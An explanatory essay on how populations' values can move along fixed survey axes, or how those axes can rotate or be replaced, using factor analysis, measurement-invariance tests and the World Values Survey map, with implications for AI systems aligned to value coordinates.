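# When people's values move along fixed axes and when the axes themselves change

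## Positions, axes and three ways a population's values can change

Researchers who study political and moral values usually ask people many questions and then reduce the answers to one or two scales. A survey might cover taxes, abortion, immigration, religion and the army, and the published result might be a left–right score for each respondent, or a map with an economic scale and a cultural one. Political scientists do the same with legislators' votes and party manifestos. Researchers now apply this method to language models too. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* that political audits usually reduce each model to one point on a political compass.

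Such summaries work well when the scales keep their meaning and people only shift along them. But sometimes the scales stop matching what people disagree about, and the old scores become hard to interpret.

### From many answers to a few axes

Suppose an office canteen asks its regulars to rate twenty dishes. People who like the vindaloo also tend to like the kimchi stew and the jalapeño soup. If you know how much a colleague enjoys chilli heat, you can guess a good part of that colleague's ratings. Enjoyment of heat is an axis, meaning a direction along which people differ, inferred from many answers that tend to vary together. How much heat a person enjoys is that person's position on the axis. A dish's loading is how strongly its ratings depend on this position. The loading is high for the vindaloo and near zero for the apple crumble.

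A second axis, say a liking for meat, would improve the guesses. The span of the two axes is every set of ratings that some mixture of the two tastes could produce. A colleague who cannot stand coriander has a dislike outside that span, because no combination of positions on heat and meat can capture it.

Factor analysis, the family of statistical methods behind many of these summaries, puts the idea in one equation:

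$$x = m + Lf + e$$

Here $x$ lists one person's answers, $m$ lists the average answer to each question, and $f$ lists the person's position on each axis. $L$ is a table of loadings, with a row for each question and a column for each axis. Multiplying $L$ by $f$ gives the amount by which the person's positions should raise or lower each answer. The remainder, $e$, is noise, which consists of slips, misread questions, and opinions specific to one question. With two axes, a person's answer to a question is the average answer, plus, for each axis, the question's loading times the person's position, plus noise.

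The analyst observes only $x$ and has to estimate everything else from it. Poole's *Recovering a Basic Space From a Set of Issue Scales* (1998) describes this geometrically. If 500 people place themselves on fifteen issue scales, each person is a point in a fifteen-dimensional space. If two axes lie behind the answers, the points should sit close to a flat two-dimensional sheet, which is the span. The method finds the sheet with the smallest sum of squared errors. When Poole analysed an American election survey from 1980, a single axis explained about half the variance in people's positions on the issues, which is a lot for one number per person.

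An analyst can draw the two axes on the sheet at any angle and the equation will fit exactly as well, because recomputing everyone's positions cancels out the rotation. Analysts therefore need a convention, and a common one is to run the first axis along the direction in which people differ most, called the main line of disagreement. They then look at the questions with the heaviest loadings and choose a name for the axis, such as "left–right".

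### Why opinions go together

Fewer than fifteen axes can summarise the answers to fifteen questions only if people's opinions are related. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, gave the standard account of why they are. Converse calls this relation constraint, and defines it as how well one could predict a person's other attitudes from knowing one of them. In Converse's example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security is probably a conservative, and probably also opposes nationalising private industry and steeply progressive income taxes.

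Logic supplies little of this constraint. Nobody can consistently want more government spending, less revenue and a healthier budget balance, yet the American adults who favoured more welfare services tended to be the most insistent on cutting taxes. Some constraint is psychological, because a broad conviction, such as Converse's example of the survival of the fittest, can hold many narrower opinions together. Converse put most weight on social sources. People in similar circumstances have similar interests, and a tiny number of people assemble ideas into packages that everyone else picks up whole, often learning which ideas go together without learning why.

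People can also combine opinions into different packages. The Shakers, like the Amish, dressed plainly and withdrew from the world, but they prized machinery, which the Amish shun, and built a prototype of the washing machine. In 1964 the American temperance movement looked like a natural part of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important alliances with the urban left, which its supporters could justify equally well from temperance doctrine. Swatton (2025), in *Low-Dimensional Ideology is a Special Case of the Manifold Hypothesis*, makes the general point that the common sense about which opinions belong together varies with time and place.

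An axis found in this way summarizes who disagrees with whom, and need not be a principle that anyone holds. In Converse's sample of the American electorate, only about 2.5% of people relied on an abstract yardstick such as liberal versus conservative when they talked about politics, and another 9% mentioned one without relying on it much. Politicians and activists hold more consistent sets of opinions, but principle may not be the reason. Coppock and Green (2022) studied a sample of such elites whose opinions went together at any one time but lacked what Converse called dynamic constraint, where changing one opinion forces a person to adjust others. One of their experiments suggests that elites may be more consistent because they are more likely to be scolded for inconsistency.

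Swatton takes a stronger view of the axis and thinks that a substantial share of voters have a general left–right outlook, which they use to answer survey questions on issues where they have no separate view, such as redistribution. That may well be true of those voters, but the equation fits either way, because a shared outlook and a socially learned package produce the same correlations.

### Movement, rotation and replacement

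Now let the same population answer again twenty years later.

Movement means that positions change while the axes and their meaning stay the same. In the equation, $m$ and $L$ keep their old values and only $f$ changes. *The rise of populism and the reconfiguration of the German political space* (Olbrich and Banisch, 2021) recounts a popular story of this kind about German politics, which commentators and politicians tell more than scholars do. In this story, the centre-right parties moved left on matters such as nuclear power, conscription and gay marriage, which opened a gap on the conservative side for new parties to fill. Whether or not the story is true, it assumes a fixed left–right spectrum along which the parties move.

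Rotation means that the main line of disagreement turns within the old span, because different issues now go together. In the canteen, suppose that a taste for heat and a taste for meat used to be unrelated, and that over the years most of the chilli lovers turn vegetarian. The biggest difference among the regulars now runs from hot and meatless at one end to mild and meaty at the other. Positions on the two old axes still describe everybody's form. Neither axis is the main line of disagreement any more. (Statisticians also say "rotation" when they redraw the axes on an unchanged sheet, but that is bookkeeping, and nobody's opinion is any different afterwards.)

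De Vries, Hakhverdian and Lancee (2013), in *The Dynamics of Voters' Left/Right Identification*, used surveys of Dutch voters from 1980 to 2006 and found that voters' placement of themselves between left and right came to depend more strongly on their attitudes to immigrants. The meaning of "left" and "right" changed even though voters kept using the same labels. This is less surprising if left–right is what De Vries and Marks (2012), in *The struggle over dimensionality*, call a "super-issue", a dimension that bundles whatever issues are salient in a society.

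Replacement means that the main disagreement now lies outside the span of the old axes, so they cannot describe it. According to *On the Structure of Party Competition*, this might happen when a question of deeply held values starts with a particular region or social group and the parties cannot "squeeze" it into any dimension on which they already compete. Something similar may have happened in Germany. Olbrich and Banisch compared party manifestos and found the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a new right-wing populist party, on a new dimension. They connect this dimension to a bundle of culturally right-wing positions splitting off from the older centre-right bundle. It would count as a replacement only if it also became the main dimension.

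The three kinds of change can occur together. Olbrich and Banisch examine a hypothesis that the main political division has shifted from the economic axis towards the cultural axis, while the cultural axis has itself come to be about globalisation. The parties could also be moving along the axes at the same time.

Which label fits also depends on how many axes the analyst kept. According to Schofield, Miller and Martin (2019), in *Critical Elections and Political Realignments in the United States*, civil rights became as important a division as economic rights over the presidential elections of 1964 to 1972. They propose that American politics necessarily involves two dimensions of policy, and on that view the change looks like a rotation within a plane that already existed. An analyst who had kept only an economic axis would have to call it a replacement, because a single axis spans only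 a line and rotating the axis would take it off that line.

Researchers who survey employees before and after a reorganisation have worried for decades about how to interpret a change in ratings. Staff may rate their workplace higher because it improved, because they now use the points on the scale differently, or because they have a new idea of what a good workplace is. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* says that researchers may report the difference as real change only after excluding the last two explanations. Surveys of values call for the same caution, because an average can appear to move along an old axis when in fact the questions now relate to that axis differently.

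### The claim about AI systems

Some researchers already use positions on axes as a value target, meaning the description of people's values that an AI system should follow. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) adjust a model's internal activity. They choose the strength of adjustment that brings the model closest to a given country's coordinates on two axes of the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. They also found that moving a model along one axis shifted it on the other, much as the two are correlated in the human data.

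The claim to test is that such a system can follow a population that moves along fixed axes by measuring again and updating its numbers, but that this does not work if the axes rotate or others replace them. New measurements on the old axes would then describe a disagreement that is no longer the main one, and any definition based on those coordinates would fail too. A "moderate" is someone near the middle of some axis, the "centre" is that middle, and a "biased" model is one that sits too far from it. *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (Stokes, 1963) points out that Norway's agrarian party had chosen to call itself the "Center" party, a name that refers to a different dimension from the one on which its main support rested.

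The claim looks stronger for replacement than for rotation. After a rotation, the old axes can together still describe all of the new disagreement, so a system that kept all of them is wrong only about which differences matter most. Whether that error does any damage presumably depends on whether the system's rules use the coordinates themselves or words like "centre".

Whether an axis can change also depends on where it came from. De Vries and Marks distinguish axes that researchers derive from theory before they measure anything from axes that they infer from data. If researchers define left and right as equality against inequality, that axis cannot rotate, whatever voters do. Defenders of this approach argue, in Olbrich and Banisch's summary, that one can only see ideological change against a constant frame of reference. Measuring movement does require some such frame, but a fixed axis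 may stop describing who disagrees with whom, and repeating the old questions may never reveal this. *Charting multidimensional ideological polarization across demographic groups in the United States* (2023) uses a method that requires the same questions throughout, and acknowledges in its discussion that following the same issues over time misses significant political changes of the past 30 years.

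This matters mainly for AI systems meant to serve people for years rather than a few months. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, treats change in the target as a separate problem from deciding what the target should be and from finding out what people want. Großmann adds that AI systems may shift the values by which people later judge them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, warn that alignment that does not adapt risks value lock-in, where the values of one period become hard to change.

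Re-measuring people's values regularly is probably enough to track movement along an axis, but it can miss a change in the axis itself. Suppose a Dutch assistant was built in 1980 with instructions to stay midway between left and right, and its makers surveyed voters every year using the original economic questions. By 2006 it could be exactly in the middle on those questions and still be well to one side on immigration, which by then had much more to do with what voters meant by left and right.

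## A constructed electorate: telling the changes apart by calculation

The makers of the Dutch assistant missed the change because they kept asking the original questions. An invented electorate makes it easier to see how that happens, because we know exactly what changed in it.

Suppose every voter has a position on economics and a position on culture, where higher numbers are more right-wing and both averages are zero. Economic positions have a variance of 4 and cultural positions a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so voters typically sit about 2 points from the middle on economics and about 1 point on culture. The two positions are uncorrelated, and for now a survey measures both without error. A covariance matrix holds all of this, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariance, which measures how far the two positions go together, in the other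 cells:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The variance along any other direction, at an angle $\theta$ from the economic axis towards the cultural one, is

$$V(\theta)=s_{11}\cos^2\theta+s_{22}\sin^2\theta+2s_{12}\sin\theta\cos\theta$$

The leading axis is the direction with the largest $V$. Here that is economics itself, which accounts for 4 of the total variance of 5, or 80%.

### Three changes in numbers

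Movement is the simplest case. Everyone shifts by +1 on economics, and the average rises to 1. Nobody's distance from the average changes, so $S$ stays the same and the leading axis still carries 80%.

For a rotation, let both variances become 2.5 and the covariance rise from 0 to 1.5. The formula now gives $V(\theta)=2.5+1.5\sin 2\theta$, which reaches its maximum of 4 at 45 degrees. The main disagreement is now between people who are right-wing on both subjects and people who are left-wing on both. It still accounts for 4 out of 5, or 80%, of the total variance, but the old economic axis now accounts for only 50%.

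So an analyst who reports only the share of the differences that one dimension explains would report 80% at both dates. An analyst who tracked only the economic score would see its standard deviation fall from 2 to about 1.6, and might conclude that the electorate had become less divided, although the total variance is 5 both times. The old score would still seem to work, because it has a correlation of 0.89 with the new leading axis. It mainly misplaces people with mixed views. For example, a voter at +2 on economics and −2 on culture used to be clearly on the right of the main axis, and is now exactly in the centre.

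To construct a replacement, we return to the starting electorate and add a third issue on which everyone used to agree. Voters now split over it with a variance of 6, and their views on it are uncorrelated with their views on economics and culture. The total variance is 11. The new issue is the leading axis, with 6/11 of the total, and the old plane of economics and culture has the other 5/11.

| | Average on economics | Leading axis | Share on leading axis | Share on old economic axis | Share inside old plane |
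|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | economics | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Movement | 1 | economics | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Rotation | 0 | halfway between economics and culture | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Replacement | 0 | third issue | 55% | 36% | 45% |

The last row applies only if the analyst asked about the third issue. If the analyst repeats the original questionnaire instead, every number matches the first survey. The variances are 4 and 1, and economics is the leading axis, with 80% of the variance.

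### Turning the axes or turning the people

These calculations took it for granted that the questions kept their meaning. The data cannot establish that. In the equation from the previous section, $x=m+Lf+e$, one can take any rotation $R$ and put it and its inverse between the loadings and the positions:

$$Lf=LRR^{-1}f=(LR)(R^{-1}f)$$

If the analyst turns the axes one way and the people by the same angle the other way, every predicted answer stays the same. For example, if a purely economic question has loadings (1, 0) and a voter is at (2, 0), the predicted answer is 2 points above average. After a turn of 45 degrees, the loadings are (0.71, −0.71) and the voter is at (1.41, −1.41), and the products still add up to 2. *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022) shows that the same holds for parliaments, where rotating the legislators and the bills together leaves the probability of every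 vote unchanged.

Within one survey, this is only the bookkeeping mentioned earlier. Between two surveys, it becomes the identification problem, because two explanations fit the rotated electorate. The questions may have kept their meaning while people's economic and cultural views became linked. Or people's underlying positions may still have variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation, but answers to every question now depend on both positions. Both explanations predict variances of 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5, so a larger sample would not help to choose between them. Movement is ambiguous in a similar way. Everyone may have moved right by a point, or the economic questions may have become a point easier to agree with, so that $m$ rose and $f$ did not.

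To choose, the analyst needs an anchor, meaning a question, vote or person that the analyst assumes has stayed the same. Once the scale of each axis is settled, fixing the rotation of $k$ axes takes at least $k^2-k$ restrictions, or two for two axes and six for three (Peeters, 2026, *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*). Researchers who study legislatures often use people as anchors. *Bayesian spatial voting model to characterize the legislative behavior* (2021), on the Colombian Senate, recommends fixing the positions of one more legislator than there are dimensions, and choosing legislators with well-known and distinctive records. In the US Congress, linked votes can also serve as anchors.

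*Dynamic Latent Space Modeling of Inhomogeneous Poisson Network Processes* (Jian, Cao and Ward, 2026) maps 60 economies using their cooperative diplomatic events between 1995 and 2022. Countries that cooperate more than their general level of activity would predict are closer together on the map. Only the distances affect the fit, so without an anchor the whole map could rotate by a different amount at every moment. Jian and colleagues therefore pin one country at the origin and keep another on a fixed line through it. These two countries must never occupy the same point, because the direction of the line would then be arbitrary, and the 60 economies must never all fall on one straight line. Under these conditions, the distances determine the map except for mirror images.

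The drawback is that the map cannot show the pinned country moving. If that country really changed its allies, the other countries would appear to move instead. Using more anchors than the minimum helps somewhat, because the analyst can check whether they agree with one another. If one question out of ten has drifted, it will stand out from the other nine, but the check would miss a drift that all ten shared.

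Another option is to compare only the distances between people, which need no anchor. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) includes a simulation in which one of two maps of the same 100 people is rotated by 60 degrees. The rotation doesn't affect a method that uses only distances, which is the right result when the rotation comes only from how the map was drawn. But if every voter in the constructed electorate moved by a 45-degree rotation, so that a voter at (2, 0) ended up at (1.41, 1.41), the distances between voters would also stay the same, and the analyst would miss a real change.

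Anchors also do not determine where each individual stands. Peeters explains that with fifteen questions and two axes, we have to estimate seventeen unknowns from each person's fifteen answers: two positions on the axes and a private component for each question. The uncertainty disappears only as the number of questions grows very large, so a short survey is better suited to tracking a population's axes than to placing one person on them.

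### Checking whether the questions still work the same way

When researchers have repeated the same questions, they usually check them with tests of measurement invariance. They write the equation separately for each date,

$$x_t=m_t+L_tf_t+e_t$$

and then fit stricter and stricter versions of it, looking at whether each new restriction makes the fit noticeably worse.

Configural invariance requires the same number of axes at both dates, with the same questions belonging to each. If it fails, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, researchers cannot compare scores at all. Metric invariance adds that the loadings are equal, $L_1=L_2$, so that one unit on the axis means the same at both dates. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of the European Social Survey, explains that researchers may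 then compare covariances and regression coefficients. Scalar invariance adds $m_1=m_2$, so that people with the same position give the same answers on average, and only then are average positions comparable. (Whether the World Values Survey meets these standards across countries is a matter of dispute.)

Suppose the constructed electorate answers four questions on economics and four on culture, now with some noise. If voters move along the economic axis, all three conditions hold and the average economic position comes out 1 point higher. If instead one economic question had become easier to agree with, scalar invariance would fail and the analyst would know which question to suspect. But if all four had become easier in proportion to their loadings, the data would pass the test and the analyst would wrongly report that voters had moved.

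A rotation also passes all three tests. The economic questions still measure economics and the cultural questions still measure culture. Only the covariance between the two positions has changed, and the standard tests don't constrain it. Something similar happened in the example data in *Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling* (2025), which come from a questionnaire about the working alliance between therapist and client. The loadings stayed high from the first measurement to the fifteenth, but the correlations among the questionnaire's three parts rose so much that the parts may have been collapsing into one. An invariance test alone would not have detected this, so the covariances of the positions need to be checked separately.

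If the analyst had instead fitted a single left–right axis to all eight questions, the loadings of the cultural questions would have gone from zero to as large as those of the economic questions, and configural invariance would have failed.

Replacement is harder to detect because nothing about the old questions has changed, so they pass every test. Adding questions on the new issue at the second date does not make the test more sensitive, because the test requires the same questions at both dates.

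Many researchers do not run these tests. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (2026) reviewed studies that follow changes within individuals and found 597 repeated measures that needed evidence of invariance over time. The original researchers reported a test for 35.8% of them, and only 16.4% reached scalar invariance.

### Comparing two maps of the same questions

Researchers who do not want to decide in advance which questions belong to which axis can fit a separate set of axes at each date and compare the results. However, each set can be rotated freely, and *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* warns that this alone can give two groups with identical structures very different loadings. It recommends rotating one solution towards the other before comparing them.

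The usual method is Procrustes rotation. For two tables of loadings, $L_1$ and $L_2$, with the same questions in the rows, it finds the rotation $Q$ that minimises the sum of squared differences between $L_1$ and $L_2Q$. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) traces an exact solution to 1966. The solution is $Q=UV^\top$, where $UDV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition (a standard way of factoring a matrix) of $L_2^\top L_1$.

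With the tables aligned, researchers compare matching columns $a$ and $b$ using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

$$\phi=\frac{\sum_i a_ib_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the loadings are proportional, and 0 means no agreement. *What's hampering measurement invariance* treats values between 0.85 and 0.95 as high similarity and values above 0.95 as virtual identity, though *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* points out that such thresholds are mostly rules of thumb. They are also quite generous, because the coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the two columns, so 0.95 corresponds to a turn of 18 degrees. An axis that turned by 9 degrees between each survey and the next would score 0.99 every time, yet turn by 45 degrees over five steps. It therefore helps to compare each survey with the first one as well as with the previous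 one.

A bigger problem is that the alignment can remove the change the analyst is looking for. In the constructed electorate, the leading axes before and after the rotation have a congruence of 0.71, a clear failure to match. After Procrustes rotation (with each axis's loadings scaled by the spread of voters along it), the coefficients for the two axes are 0.92 and 0.97. If the analyst first gives both axes equal length, both coefficients are exactly 1. The method treats any turn as an arbitrary choice of axes, even when the turn is real. *Stochastic Approximation EM for Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (2019) makes a milder version of this point, that a rigid rotation towards a target may conceal slight shifts in the factor space.

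Jian and colleagues use the method more safely. To get starting values for their map, they fit the earlier and later halves of the period separately, with the same two anchor countries in each. Procrustes then only selects among four mirror images, so it cannot remove a real rotation by some other angle.

Principal angles compare whole spans instead of single axes. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one span and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in their own spans. To compute the angles, one writes each span as a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, multiplies the transpose of one matrix by the other, and takes the inverse cosines of the product's singular values, as *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)* (2022) describes.

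For the rotated electorate, both principal angles between the old plane and the new one are zero, because the planes are the same. The angles show that all the variation is still within the original plane, but they don't show that the main axis has turned. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026), which applies the method to weather forecasts, notes that principal angles ignore the variance along each direction.

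After the replacement, the two leading axes are the third issue and economics. The angles between their plane and the old one are 0 and 90 degrees, and the 90-degree angle reveals the change. Comparing the old plane with the full three-dimensional space can hide the change, because the usual count gives only two angles, and both are zero since the old plane lies inside that space. *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)* counts the leftover dimension as a further angle of 90 degrees, so the change is visible in this comparison too.

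The simplest test is to measure the new leading axis's angle to the old leading axis and its angle to the old plane. Movement gives 0 and 0 degrees, the rotation gives 45 and 0, and the replacement gives 90 and 90. Real cases will often fall in between. The angles also mean little when the two largest variances are close. If they were 2.6 and 2.4, for example, ordinary sampling error could rotate the leading axis substantially without anyone changing their mind.

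### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Staff might rate their workplace higher after a reorganisation for three reasons. The workplace may really have improved (alpha change), staff may be using the scale differently (beta change), or they may have a new idea of what the scale measures (gamma change). Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager defined these terms in 1976, and Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein (1984) quote the definitions in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change*.

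Alpha change is the same as movement. Beta change can look like movement when there is none. Gamma change includes both rotation and replacement without distinguishing between them, and it also includes questions whose meaning has changed.

Telling the three apart was difficult in practice. The original method compared factor structures before and after, and two of its inventors later wrote that they were not prepared to specify what would count as beta change in it. Schmitt and colleagues tried three newer methods on 110 students who rated their instructor twice, some just before the first exam and some just after. A method based on increasingly strict factor models detected beta change in both groups, and gamma change among the students who had not yet sat the exam. A method based on the congruence coefficient detected little of either, except perhaps on one scale. Nobody could tell which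 method was right, because nobody knew whether the students' standards had changed. Schmitt and colleagues suggested testing the methods on simulated data, where the answer would be known.

Health researchers call the same problem response shift. A patient rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3, because "the worst pain imaginable" has become worse. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) uses this example for recalibration and traces the idea back to the typology of 1976. The other two types in the standard account are reprioritization, where some parts of a concept such as quality of life come to matter more than others, and reconceptualization, where the patient counts different things as part of that concept.

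*Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) ties each type of response shift to a term in the factor equation. A change in $m$, meaning a change in an average answer that people's positions do not explain, indicates recalibration. A loading that grows or shrinks indicates reprioritization, and a loading that appears or vanishes indicates reconceptualization. Any remaining change in people's average positions counts as true change. The method lets the covariances between the axes vary, so with separate axes for economics and culture it would find no response shift in the rotated electorate. The factor-model method in the instructor study would report gamma change for the same data, because it counts changed covariances as gamma change.

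Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, reviewed 173 studies, 89 of which reported enough to compare results with and without an adjustment for response shift. In 61 of the 89 (69%), the adjustment altered the statistical significance or size of at least one change, or a decision based on it. In one study of adolescents, a significant deterioration in "mood and emotions" became a significant improvement.

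The 69% probably overstates the problem for surveys of values. Most of the studies asked patients to recall and re-rate how they had been at the start, and memory can distort such ratings. Among the 17 studies that used factor models like those described here, the adjustment mattered in only 5. Ignoring response shift is clearly risky, but that does not mean most measured changes are illusions.

### What a change of basis can repair

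Once an analyst has found a rotation inside a span that the survey already covers, the repair is simple arithmetic. With $e$ for a voter's position on economics and $c$ for culture, the positions on the two new axes are

$$a=\frac{e+c}{\sqrt2},\qquad b=\frac{c-e}{\sqrt2}$$

A voter at +2 on economics and −1 on culture scores 0.71 on the new leading axis and −2.12 on the other. This conversion, called a change of basis, loses no information, because the analyst can reverse it to recover the original +2 and −1. The analyst can also apply it to old records, placing people who answered twenty years ago on today's leading axis without surveying them again. But the analyst still needs new data and an anchor to estimate the angle. The analyst also can't work out from the arithmetic whether a word like "moderate" should now refer to the new axis or stay with the old one.

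No such formula exists for a replacement. Suppose two voters are both at +2 on economics and −1 on culture, but one is at +3 on the third issue and the other at −3. They are on opposite sides of the main disagreement but have the same coordinates on the old axes, so any calculation from those coordinates gives the same result for both. Since the third issue has no correlation with the other two, the best guess of either voter's position on it is the overall average, and the error variance is 6, the issue's entire variance.

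If the new issue were correlated with an old axis, the old records would recover part of it. If its correlation with economics were 0.5, for instance, they would account for a quarter of its variance. Measuring the rest requires new questions. Once people have answered those, the span has three dimensions, and a change of basis can handle any later rotation within it. People who answered only the earlier survey will still have no measured position on the third issue.

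The same gap can appear when the axes have only rotated, if the analyst has discarded information. Someone who stored only the economic scores, because the economic axis carried 80% of the variance, has no cultural scores to put into the formula.

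## The World Values Survey map: countries and AI models placed on fixed axes

The best-known map of people's values places countries on two axes. The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, work and politics since 1981, and now has data from more than 120 countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised the answers in a chart usually called the Inglehart–Welzel map. It is probably the closest thing to a standard set of coordinates for a population's values, and researchers and journalists have begun to place AI models on it.

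In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) describe a vertical axis that runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. In traditional societies, religion matters a great deal, and people defer to authority and tend to reject abortion, divorce and euthanasia. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. People in societies at the survival end put economic and physical security first, trust others less, and tend to be intolerant of foreigners and gay people.

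### Ten questions and two axes

The questionnaire has about 250 questions, but ten indicators are enough to draw the map. The University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* gives their wording and shows how closely each one follows its axis across 65 societies, using surveys from 1990 and 1996.

| Traditional end | Correlation with axis | Survival end | Correlation with axis |
|---|---|---|---|
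| God is very important in my life | 0.91 | Security matters more than self-expression | 0.86 |
| Children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination | 0.88 | I am not very happy | 0.81 |
| Abortion is never justifiable | 0.78 | Homosexuality is never justifiable | 0.78 |
| I have a strong sense of national pride | 0.78 | I have not signed a petition and never would | 0.77 |
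| More respect for authority would be good | 0.72 | You have to be very careful about trusting people | 0.56 |

For the indicator on security and self-expression, respondents must choose the two most important of four national goals. Someone who picks order and stable prices counts as a materialist, someone who picks free speech and more say in government counts as a postmaterialist, and anyone who picks one from each pair falls in between.

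The analyst runs a factor analysis on the countries' average answers, then applies a varimax rotation. The rotation turns the axes so that each question loads heavily on one and as little as possible on the other, which makes the axes easier to name. Together the two axes account for more than 70% of the variance between countries on the ten indicators. Inglehart had earlier found that two such axes accounted for over half of the variance in more than twenty indicators.

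Because each data point is a country, the axes describe how national averages differ, and people within a country may disagree along different axes. For example, publics nearer the survival end are more favourable to state ownership of industry (a correlation of 0.74) and also more likely to think that men make better political leaders (0.88). An American would probably expect the first opinion on the left and the second on the right.

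### Whether the loadings stay the same

A country's movement on the map is meaningful only if both positions were calculated with the same factor loadings, or with loadings that differ too little to matter.

In an encouraging early test, Inglehart and Baker repeated the 1990–91 factor analysis on the 1995–98 surveys and found the same two axes, even though the new data included 23 more countries. This result is weaker than finding equal loadings, because an axis can rotate by several degrees and still fit its old name, but it rules out the axes being a fluke of one set of countries.

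The loadings do not seem to be fixed, though. The World Values Survey's *Cultural map changing over time* (2015) says that its researchers develop the map for each wave from the available results. The combined data file for 1981 to 2022 includes a ready-made score on the traditional–secular axis, which a Swedish data catalogue lists as QoG's *REGR factor score 1 for analysis 1*, the default label that a common statistics program gives to a score saved from a factor analysis. Most likely, someone fitted one set of loadings to the pooled surveys. If so, a country's scores are comparable across waves within one release of the file, but may not be comparable between releases.

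Standardisation matters as much as the loadings. Factor scores normally average zero across whatever data the analyst used. Suppose three invented countries score −1, 0 and +1 on the self-expression axis, and each rises by 0.5 before the next survey. An analyst who standardises each wave separately gets −1, 0 and +1 both times and concludes that nothing changed. An analyst who pools the waves and subtracts the overall average can see the rise, because the first country goes from −1.25 to −0.75, the second from −0.25 to 0.25 and the third from 0.75 to 1.25.

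Changing the mix of countries can create apparent movement as well as hide real movement. Inglehart and Welzel say that the early surveys over-represented rich countries, because it was harder to find colleagues and money in poor ones, and that the 1999–2001 wave added twelve new countries, most of them less developed. Adding poorer countries lowers the average, so restandardising the scores with them included would move Sweden up and to the right even if Swedes' values stayed the same.

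Comparing two published maps is also a poor way to measure how far a country has moved. The Institute for Futures Studies, whose *World Values Survey* page offers maps from several waves, warns that they are hand-drawn and approximate.

Euste, Arjonillo and Saloma instead extract a separate map from each of the seven waves, according to the University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps* (2026). This lets the axes change between waves. But each wave then has its own coordinates, so following a country from one wave to the next requires aligning the maps, which can remove a real rotation of the axes.

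### Why countries move

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that countries have kept very stable positions relative to one another since the early 1980s. But populations that become richer and better educated, live longer and have fewer children tend to move from the lower left of the map towards the upper right.

Inglehart argues that people who grow up short of money or physically unsafe learn to prioritize money and safety, and mostly still do as adults even if they later become comfortable. People who grow up secure take security for granted and care more about self-expression and quality of life. When a country gets richer, its values therefore change slowly, as younger generations replace older ones.

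A country can move along the map's axes even if no individual's values change. Suppose that in five years 8% of a country's adults die and are replaced by young adults who score one point higher on one axis. The national average rises by 0.08, which a survey might easily miss. If the gap between the two groups stays at one point for forty years, the average rises by 0.64.

Inglehart and Welzel add two qualifications. Economic development comes in stages, and industrialisation changes values differently from the later growth of services. A society's religious and political history also has a lasting effect on its values. Protestant Europe is about half a standard deviation higher on both axes than its wealth and political history would predict, while the United States is more traditional than other similarly rich countries. Decades of communist rule made people more secular and more concerned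 with survival. Economic factors alone explain 76% of the variance between countries on the self-expression axis but only 33% on the traditional–secular axis, where cultural heritage alone explains 56%.

They tested the theory by predicting where 64 societies would be on the map in 1999–2001, including twelve that had never taken part in the surveys before. The predictions used income per head five years earlier, the share of workers in industry or services, years of communist rule, and a correction for each cultural zone based on the 1981–1995 surveys. On average, a society's predicted and observed positions fell within a circle covering less than 2% of the map.

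This is good evidence that positions on the map have a stable relationship to economic and religious history. But it is not a strong test of movement, because countries mostly keep their places. A forecast of no movement might have done nearly as well for the societies already on the map. Inglehart and Welzel even left generational replacement out of their formula because they considered its effects over five years modest.

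Change along fixed axes is about the easiest kind for an AI system that follows coordinates. Waves of the survey last a little over five years on average, and a system that updated its coordinates after each wave would rarely be far out of date, provided that the questions mean the same thing in every wave and every country.

### Do the questions hang together everywhere?

Critics have doubted for decades that the map's axes measure the same values in every country. In 1998 MacIntosh found that the survey's questions on postmaterialism did not form a single scale and that some worked differently in different countries. Alemán and Woods (2016) tested both axes and found that the statistical models fitted the data poorly and the measurements were not invariant across countries. They found the same problems with the index of emancipative values, a related measure that Welzel developed later.

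Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, found that the index's scale was not invariant across cultural zones or countries, and that it mixed several value dimensions that relate differently to political outcomes such as effective democracy. Using an approximate Bayesian test, which tolerates small differences in loadings, Sokolov did find that "pro-choice values", or views on matters like abortion, divorce and homosexuality, were comparable across countries. This grouping is slightly awkward for the map, which uses abortion to measure one axis and homosexuality to measure the other.

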